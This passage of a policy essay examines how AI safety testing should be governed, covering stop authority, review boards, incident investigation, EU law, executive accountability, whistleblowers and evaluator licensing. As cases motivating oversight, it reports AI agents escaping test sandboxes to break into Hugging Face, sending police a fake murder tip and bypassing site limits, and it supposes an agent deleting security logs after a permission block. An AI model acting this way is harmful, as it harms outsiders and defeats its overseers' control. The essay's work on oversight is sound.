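That person needs the authority to stop the whole test without first persuading an executive who is waiting for the results. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is a long time for a fast-moving agent, so it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards. Authority over restarts matters just as much, because OpenAI resumed its tests in July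 before it understood what had gone wrong.

Evaluators should also have to tell affected people within a fixed time. European data protection law is a useful model. An organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if they face a high risk. By that standard, Anthropic's three-day notice in July was about right, but the nine days it took to tell the Philadelphia police were too long. The first message can be short, because a victim mainly needs to know what happened, when, and whom to call.

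Most of the delay came before discovery, however. The false tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days and the January intrusion for about seven months. A deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to search their logs. Evaluators should therefore also have to search a test's logs within, say, two days of its end if the test might have touched the internet. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that automated searches on this scale are practical, though they can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did.

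Laws on reporting incidents to the government don't fill this gap. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In October, the White House began requiring AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). An official who receives such a report might not tell the company whose database an agent has copied.

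### Lessons from hospitals and laboratories

American universities and hospitals have long used ethics boards to review research on people before it starts. Under federal rules, a board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes, reject it, or suspend it after unexpected serious harm. Members can't vote on their own projects.

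These boards can be slow and inconsistent. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, by Lee Green and colleagues (2006), followed one low-risk study through the ethics boards of 43 clinics for American veterans. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick one, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. An AI developer might release several models in that time.

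The boards' rules also protect the subjects of a study better than bystanders. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see if the maintainers would catch it. The university's ethics board decided that this wasn't research on human subjects. The maintainers were furious when they found out, and in 2021 they banned the university from contributing. A board that used the same definition might have let AISI's test go ahead, because the models were the subjects and the maintainers were never meant to be involved. A review board for AI tests would need an explicit duty to consider anyone the agent might reach.

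Clinical trials have a second safeguard for problems that appear after a trial is approved. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician who aren't running the trial, looks at the results as they come in. It often agrees in advance which results would justify stopping. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, saw 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the others. It recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer stopped it the same day.

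These committees usually only advise, and the company that pays for the trial also appoints them. They may meet every few months, which would be too slow for an agent that can break into a company in an afternoon. Their stopping rule is still worth copying. Evaluators could decide in advance that any contact with an unapproved system ends the test, and have software enforce the rule immediately. An independent person would then decide whether to restart the test.

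Institutional biosafety committees are probably the closest model, because they deal with experiments on organisms that could escape. American laboratories that receive federal health research money for genetic engineering must have one. It needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The rules sort experiments by risk. A few need both federal and committee approval, many need only the committee's, some can start as soon as the scientists notify the committee, and the safest are exempt.

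A local committee still belongs to an institution that may prefer to keep accidents quiet. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory accident. The university should have told federal officials immediately, but the officials learned of it more than a year later, after an outside group requested the records. The government suspended the university's work on dangerous germs, and the university paid a $1 million fine. AI developers would have similar reasons to keep quiet, so the committee's outside members should be able to report an accident to a public authority without the developer's permission. Government testers such as AISI need the same kind of review from outside their own institute.

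### Who should investigate afterwards

The National Transportation Safety Board, not the agency that regulates airlines, leads the investigation when an American airliner crashes. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the regulator's mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The president nominates its five members, no more than three of whom can belong to the same party. The board can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or change the rules. It makes recommendations, and the department has 90 days to answer those addressed to it. Courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording.

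The board lets manufacturers and airlines help with investigations because they know the aircraft best. *Safety in the Skies*, a study by the research organisation RAND, warned that this creates conflicts of interest when a company faces large claims. Full reports often take a year or more, though the board normally publishes basic facts within weeks.

No equivalent exists for AI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says the agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, but that it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary. The terms are generous, but the company under investigation still chose the investigator.

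The British case is more awkward because the tester was a government institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside what it called an independent report. AISI had published that report, so it was independent of Anthropic but not of the institute that had left internet access on. AISI had also said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an outside review, and was still working out the scope.

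A small public investigation board could handle such cases, with the power to demand logs from developers, evaluators and government institutes. It could publish the basic facts within 30 days and its recommendations later, since a two-year investigation might end after the model is out of use. Charnock and colleagues argue that investigations go faster when evaluators already know a developer's systems and have agreed on access beforehand. Embedded evaluators could therefore help the board, but they shouldn't lead an investigation into a test they helped run or approve.

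### Does European law exempt research?

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

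They have a good textual argument. Under Article 2(8), the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Europe also has a policy reason for the exemption, since it doesn't want researchers to need a regulator's permission for every experiment.

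Lawyers on the other side can point to the end of the same article, which says the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a working company is operating in the real world, but the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI could reply that it was trying to run a laboratory test and that an accident didn't turn it into real-world testing.

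The Commission has a stronger case where the model was already on the market. Claude Haiku 4.5 was on sale when it sent the false police tip, and Anthropic had deliberately directed it to live websites. The act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But this duty applies only to models the act classes as posing systemic risk, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

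The exemption therefore seems strongest for OpenAI's internal model and weakest for models already on sale, but no court has ruled on this. Even if the companies win, other European laws on hacking and personal data still apply. Legislators could settle the matter by exempting a test only while it stays contained. A developer could still experiment in private, but would have to give notice and an explanation once the experiment reached someone else.

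### Would review slow urgent safety research?

If evaluators spend their few days with a new model waiting for a committee, the public may get a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The 286-day median for veterans' clinics makes this worry about delay reasonable. Criminals won't wait for ethics approval, and a test without internet access may underestimate what they could do with the same model.

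Accidents also cause delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a major form of training on its latest models and moved staff to security work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests in July and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations in October. Ten days of review would have been a short delay in comparison if it had prevented these accidents, but it might not have, because a committee could easily have approved OpenAI's supposedly sealed environment.

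The best answer to the objection is to review only the risky tests closely, as biosafety committees do. Suppose an evaluator plans three tests of a new model. In the first, the model answers biology questions on a computer with no outside connection. In the second, an agent tries to break into a simulated company on a closed network. In the third, the same agent has internet access.

| Test | Main danger to outsiders | Who approves it | Longest wait | Conditions |
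|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline question set | Dangerous answers leak | The team completes a checklist, and a safety officer later checks a sample | None | Secure storage for the answers |
| Agent in a closed network | The agent finds a way out | A trained reviewer from outside the team | Two working days | An escape check before the start, automatic shutdown if the agent gets out, and a named person on call |
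| Agent with internet access | The agent deceives or attacks strangers | A committee of five, two of them from outside the organisation | Ten working days | A short list of permitted sites, live supervision by a person and software, and a search of the logs within two days |

Suppose an organisation runs 800 offline question sets, 170 tests in closed networks and 30 tests with internet access each year. If the reviewer spends four hours on each closed test and the committee spends 60 hours on each open one, review takes 2,480 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. Sending all 1,000 tests to the committee would take 60,000 hours, the work of about 34 employees.

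The testing team shouldn't choose the tier alone, because it has a reason to prefer the quickest one. It may also be mistaken about its own test. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their hacking tests were offline, so those tests would have gone to a single reviewer. Because teams can make this mistake, the escape check and the automatic shutdown are the most important conditions in the second tier. If an agent escapes, the test should move up a tier and restart only with the committee's approval.

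A test's subject should not decide its tier either. Anthropic's exercise on random web pages had nothing to do with hacking or weapons, but it belonged in the third tier because the pages were real. A committee member from outside the company might well have asked what would happen if the model found a form on one of them.

Urgent tests need faster approval. American drug rules let a doctor use an experimental treatment in a life-threatening emergency without prior approval from an ethics board, as long as the doctor reports it within five working days. The chair of an AI committee could similarly approve a test within hours if, for example, a model already in public use seemed to be helping someone plan an attack. The committee would review the decision within five days, and the evaluator would still need live supervision and someone ready to stop the test.

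## Holding safety staff and executives responsible

In July 2026, OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders involved didn't know how significant a warning from May was. Asking who was responsible combines three questions: who decided to resume, who must explain the decision, and who bears the consequences if it was a bad one.

A product executive could approve a release that later fails, leave the head of safety to explain it to regulators, and keep a bonus while a tester loses their job. A law that only requires "accountability" won't prevent this, because a company can comply by naming someone who had no say in the decision.

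Developers could improve their risk governance a lot by copying each other. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median for risk governance was 20%, but a company that matched the best framework on every point would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in any area they examined. Other industries have used most of these arrangements for decades, so AI developers can't blame immature science for not having them.

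### A named executive

Of the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive for these risks in any detail, and eight had nothing comparable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them, and one person can't do both credibly. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to assign separate responsibilities for managing a serious risk, monitoring it, checking that the controls work, and overseeing all of this from the board.

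Britain has gone further with its banks. Since 2016, each senior bank manager has had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine them personally. In 2018, regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. He kept his job, but he had to pay the fine himself rather than have the bank's shareholders pay it.

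A named executive can also become a scapegoat. If the head of safety can't delay a launch, the law should hold the chief executive responsible for the launch. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally accountable for reviewing embedded evaluators' findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and then to a government body if the company still failed to act.

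### Written reasons for overruling safety advice

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do next. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any advisory committee, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. That is defensible, because advisers with a veto would become the decision-makers, and someone else would have to challenge them. But leaders who reject safety advice should have to record that they did so.

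The British government has a good procedure for this. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that a department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction to proceed. The minister can still go ahead but takes responsibility for the decision, and the department normally publishes the direction and sends a copy to the national auditor.

An AI executive who rejects a formal safety recommendation could similarly write a page giving the recommendation, the evidence for it and the reasons for rejecting it, and send this to a board committee before the release. Company lawyers may object that the page would hurt the company in court. Some executives would avoid writing it by not asking for advice, so the rule should also require them to get a written recommendation before every major release.

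### Internal auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that developers should employ auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors. These auditors would check whether the company's risk management works. Unlike outside auditors, they would work at the company all year and know it well. Schuett thinks they could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, such a team might have asked in June why the warning from May hadn't reached the right people.

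Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, did not mention internal audits of AI risks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. The White House accord now requires an internal team to check each company's monitoring. That team will be much more useful if the board, rather than the executives who run the monitoring, sets its pay and chooses its leaders.

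Schuett concedes that internal audit may not be enough. Wells Fargo had a large audit department while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2025, an American bank regulator ordered the bank's former chief auditor to pay $7 million over his part in the failure.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. It can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

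Little is public about how the committee uses these powers. Сизов reports that by September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of them. The committee's authority over releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. To stop the attack, the committee would have had to ask about internal tests.

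It gained a more outspoken member that month. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a central method for training chatbots while at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could help them do this, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many releases it reviews, delays or makes conditional each year.

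Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but can choose some of its directors, and over time a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic also consults the trust on changes to its safety policy and sends it the reports behind release decisions. The trust therefore has more influence over who runs the company than over any particular model. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

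Even strong legal powers can be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A committee that blocks a valuable release could face similar pressure from employees who own shares, so it needs support from a regulator or court in addition to its formal powers.

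### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Boeing's approval process for the 737 MAX depended on company employees who were supposed to act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' staff make many of the decisions about whether an aircraft meets safety rules. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees took part, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

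The FAA had sensible reasons for letting Boeing employees do some of its certification work. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the FAA couldn't have hired enough people to do it all. But in a 2016 company survey, while Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, 39% of those employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

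Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator in 2012, and had found the condition "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over their own specialists on other safety questions, so hiring more government experts wouldn't have fixed every problem.

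Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and shareholders bore most of the financial cost. Hardly anyone had to answer personally for the decisions. The chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative and give them an adviser at the agency. It also set civil penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work, required manufacturers to disclose important safety information, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because the company could still punish people through their pay or layoff ranking.

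Testers at AI developers are in a similar position when governments rely on their results. A regulator could give them a contact outside the company and penalise managers who press them to change a finding. Someone who isn't responsible for the product should set the testers' pay, since Boeing's problems continued after a reform that left pay decisions with the company.

### Refusing to sign

American states license engineers who design buildings and bridges. A licensed engineer must approve the plans for many structures and should refuse if a design is unsafe. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge. An engineer under pressure from a client can cite the risk of losing their licence as a reason to refuse.

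But a refusal may achieve nothing if someone else can sign instead. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather made it unsafe to launch *Challenger*, but their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his boss signed it. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. If an AI tester refuses to sign a safety claim, the developer should have to attach the refusal and its reasons to any version someone else signs.

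Financial auditing provides evidence on whether signatures improve the work. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name for financial years starting from April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation, auditors issued more critical opinions, and audits became more expensive. The financial crisis happened at the same time and may have made auditors more careful, although the researchers tried to account for this by comparing Britain with other countries.

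Allen Blay and colleagues (2014), however, found no clear improvement in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced signatures. The United States has required audit firms to name the partner in a public filing since 2017, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) also found no clear effect on quality. Requiring AI auditors to sign their findings is still worthwhile, because it adds little expense and identifies someone who must explain the work. But legislators shouldn't expect a signature to make up for poor access or a conflict of interest.

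### Should safety testers need a licence?

A licence would give AI safety staff a duty to the public as well as to their employer. A tester who refused to approve a misleading report could say that signing it would end their career, and the company couldn't easily replace them with someone willing to sign. A licensing body could also stop a person who falsified results at one developer from doing the same at another.

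One argument against licensing is that nobody knows what the exam should cover. Engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, but AI experts still disagree about how to infer a model's behaviour in use from its test results. A licence might give a weak method undeserved authority, as experience and credentials did for bite-mark analysis. Licensing would also keep people out of a field that already has too few. AI developers employ many of the leading experts, so they would probably have a lot of influence over the exam.

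The United States has already tried licensing software engineers, with little success. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, decided around 2000 that licensing was premature and wouldn't make software safer. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam anyway in 2013, but few employers required the licence, and only 81 people had taken the exam when the boards dropped it in 2019.

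A short code of conduct would be more realistic for now. Testers could promise not to hide unfavourable results, delete records, approve work they hadn't examined or claim more certainty than they had. These duties don't depend on settled science. For the code to have any force, employers would have to include it in contracts, and an outside body would need the power to investigate serious breaches. Legislators could consider a licence later for narrower work with established methods, perhaps starting with securing model weights against theft.

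### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Staff may hesitate to speak to outsiders after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

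Balesni believes OpenAI fired the safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, warning that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to.

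Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle this, and a person can both raise a valid concern and mishandle a secret. But embedded evaluators rely on employees talking to them freely, so an unexplained dismissal can damage an evaluation even if it was justified. A board committee could review the evidence before the company dismisses safety staff over their contact with an evaluator. If the company feared an immediate leak, it could suspend the staff on full pay during the review.

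### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 might not protect someone in Korbak's position. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and forbids frontier developers to punish them for certain disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or violating the act. They can report this to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The permitted recipients don't include outside evaluators, though legislators could easily add approved ones.

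SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and tell directors about reports at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections are strong but don't cover contractors, who may do much of the testing.

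The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. People can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. However, the directive mainly protects people who report breaches of the law, and a developer can take serious risks without breaking the law.

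Contracts can stop people from speaking out even when the law would allow it. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the promise. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 the joint highest score for commitments that help staff speak up. Both companies provided for anonymous reporting in their frameworks. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but didn't promise not to retaliate. Companies still need ordinary confidentiality agreements to protect model weights and weapons research, but those agreements should state explicitly that they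 don't restrict reports to a regulator.

### Two resignations

Two people who left AI developers in 2026 had complaints that no whistleblower law was likely to resolve. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

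Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. This was his own view, not a formal company response.

David Robinson's criticism was more about how OpenAI works. In three and a half years there, he helped write its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, he argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next and relied too much on releasing systems, then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee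 quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

Their resignations drew attention to these concerns but didn't oblige anyone to answer them in detail. People who quit may also have a one-sided view, and colleagues who disagree with them usually stay and say nothing. A board committee could interview all departing safety staff, including those who don't want to speak publicly, and publish a yearly summary of their concerns and the company's replies.

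### Forgiving mistakes to learn about them

Airline pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA and avoid some punishment. The idea gained support after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at other airlines.

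The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the scheme the following year. Its staff remove identifying details from the reports, then share the lessons. The scheme has collected about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, those reports can't show how often a mistake happens, and nobody can say exactly how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

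A pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was unfit to fly. It also doesn't apply if the FAA has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of near misses, such as an agent that got past a restriction before someone stopped it. A body with no power to punish developers should run it. There are so few frontier developers that removing names might not hide which company a report came from, so the body could combine several reports before publishing a warning. If the danger were urgent, it could privately warn the other developers at once.

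Immunity should protect a person who reports an honest mistake, but not a company that ignores the report. People should lose it if they acted deliberately, committed a crime, destroyed records, lied to investigators or repeated a mistake after a clear warning. A tester who promptly reports a mistake that harmed outsiders can still deserve leniency, but the developer should have to tell the victims and compensate them, even if the report is confidential.

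### When the tester was right

Suppose a tester finds that a coding agent deletes a customer's security logs in four of the 200 attempts, or 2%, in which a permission check blocks the agent. The tester recommends delaying the release by two weeks. The head of product argues that the test was unrealistic. The executive in charge of safety agrees, guesses that the true rate is 0.2%, and approves the release. Six weeks later, a hospital discovers that the agent has deleted its record of who opened patients' files.

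The safety executive made the decision, so the head of product shouldn't be punished for giving honest but mistaken advice. The executive should explain the decision to the board committee in writing within a week. The tester should give a separate account, and internal auditors should compare both with the records from before the release, because people who know the result tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

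Whether to punish the executive should depend on whether the decision was reasonable given what the executive could have known, not just on whether it was wrong. Four deletions in 200 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 0.8% and 5%, so the executive needed a good reason to assume 0.2%. If customers' agents ran into 1,000 permission checks a day, even a 0.2% rate would mean two deletions a day. The executive's written reasons should have explained why this was acceptable.

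The developer also had an easy way to find out who was right. A one-week trial with 5% of customers would have produced about 350 blocked attempts. The developer could have expected about seven deletions if the tester's figure was right, and fewer than one if the executive's was. If the executive skipped the trial to meet a launch date, the committee could withhold a bonus and require a second person to approve future releases. If the executive hid the tester's warning from the committee, dismissal would be appropriate. If there were no written reasons, the committee should assume that the executive had no good reasons.

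The tester should have the same protection whether or not the warning proves right, since people who fear being wrong will report only the dangers they are certain about. The committee should also review warnings that didn't end in an accident. Suppose the executive overruled 20 warnings in a year, believing that each had a 5% chance of being right. The executive would then expect about one to prove right. If the estimates were sound and the warnings unrelated, the chance of five or more proving right would be only about 1 in 400. If that many did, the committee should stop letting that executive overrule testers alone.

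## Licensing, inspecting and disciplining evaluators

Hardly anyone can punish an outside evaluator who runs a bad safety test. Anybody in the United States can sell AI evaluations without a licence. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Illinois's audit law calls for competent and financially independent auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it doesn't name an authority to decide who qualifies.

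A supervisor of evaluators can decide whom to admit, inspect their work, order corrections, and suspend or remove those who don't improve. The schemes that American states created in 2026 deal mostly with admission.

### California's two laws

California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. The first lets evaluators ask the state to designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the final text. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to describe their staff's qualifications, their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. They may take money from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

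The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO. It has to consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's honesty or competence. These are sensible grounds, but the agency may struggle to discover such problems because SB 813 doesn't expressly let it inspect an IVO's files or repeat its tests. The bill relies instead on a yearly report in which each IVO describes its own methods and funding.

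The second law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory but sets lower requirements for new auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may not count. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show minimum experience.

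Registered auditors then face stricter rules. They can't audit their own work or assign someone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years and report what they couldn't examine. An earlier draft, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) reproduces, would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for a year after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

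The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct. Before removing an auditor from the register, it must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Complaints are a weak basis for supervision, because the developer is often the only outsider who sees the work closely, and it has no reason to complain about a lenient audit. The auditor's own employees are a better source, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency must pass its findings to the state's accountancy board, which knows a lot about auditing but probably little about AI.

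The register could be expensive for small firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) relayed an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered $5 million, each would pay $250,000. A large consulting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might have to close.

### Connecticut's pilot

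Connecticut will let up to five organisations verify AI models in a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant chooses which harms to check for and proposes an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and a target. The state approves or rejects the proposal. This is a reasonable way to compare approaches while nobody knows which is best, but an organisation could propose an easy target to attract customers.

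The pilot has a better rule on removal than California's laws because it holds evaluators responsible for results as well as paperwork. The consumer protection commissioner can revoke an organisation's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the organisation was supposed to check for, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. If that harm were a biological attack, revocation would come too late. Ohio legislators have proposed another useful ground for revocation, that an evaluator's methods have become obsolete.

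Connecticut has provided no dedicated money for the pilot, and the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the organisations may have verified very few models.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be a non-profit organisation so that it could change its methods as quickly as the industry does, but the government would have the final say on its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, so that an evaluator might qualify to test whether models can help with biological weapons but not to check whether their weights are safe from theft.

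Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

| Scheme | Do evaluators have to join? | Admission | Later checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | No | The agency assesses expertise, methods and independence | Yearly report by the evaluator | Loss of designation |
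| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Yes, for covered audits | Fee and documents | Investigation after a complaint | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| Connecticut pilot (October 2027 to March 2031) | No | The department approves up to five organisations | Yearly report and shared data | Loss of approval |
| Auditor of auditors (proposal) | Not settled | Accreditation by grade and speciality | Review of audit quality | Loss of accreditation |
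| PCAOB (financial audits) | Yes, to audit listed companies | Registration | Inspection every year or at least every three years | Fines, bans and loss of registration |

### What the ISO standards require

California's agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria. The two most relevant come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

The ISO/IEC 17025 standard covers testing laboratories of all kinds, such as those that test food, metals or blood. A laboratory must act impartially, show that its staff are competent and confirm that its methods work for their intended purpose. It must estimate the uncertainty in its results, keep records that let someone else repeat a test, and compare its results with other laboratories' where possible. An accreditation body sends experts to watch the work and visits again later. An evaluator that tests AI models could meet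 most of these requirements now. The hardest would be confirming that its methods work, since researchers still disagree about what many AI tests measure.

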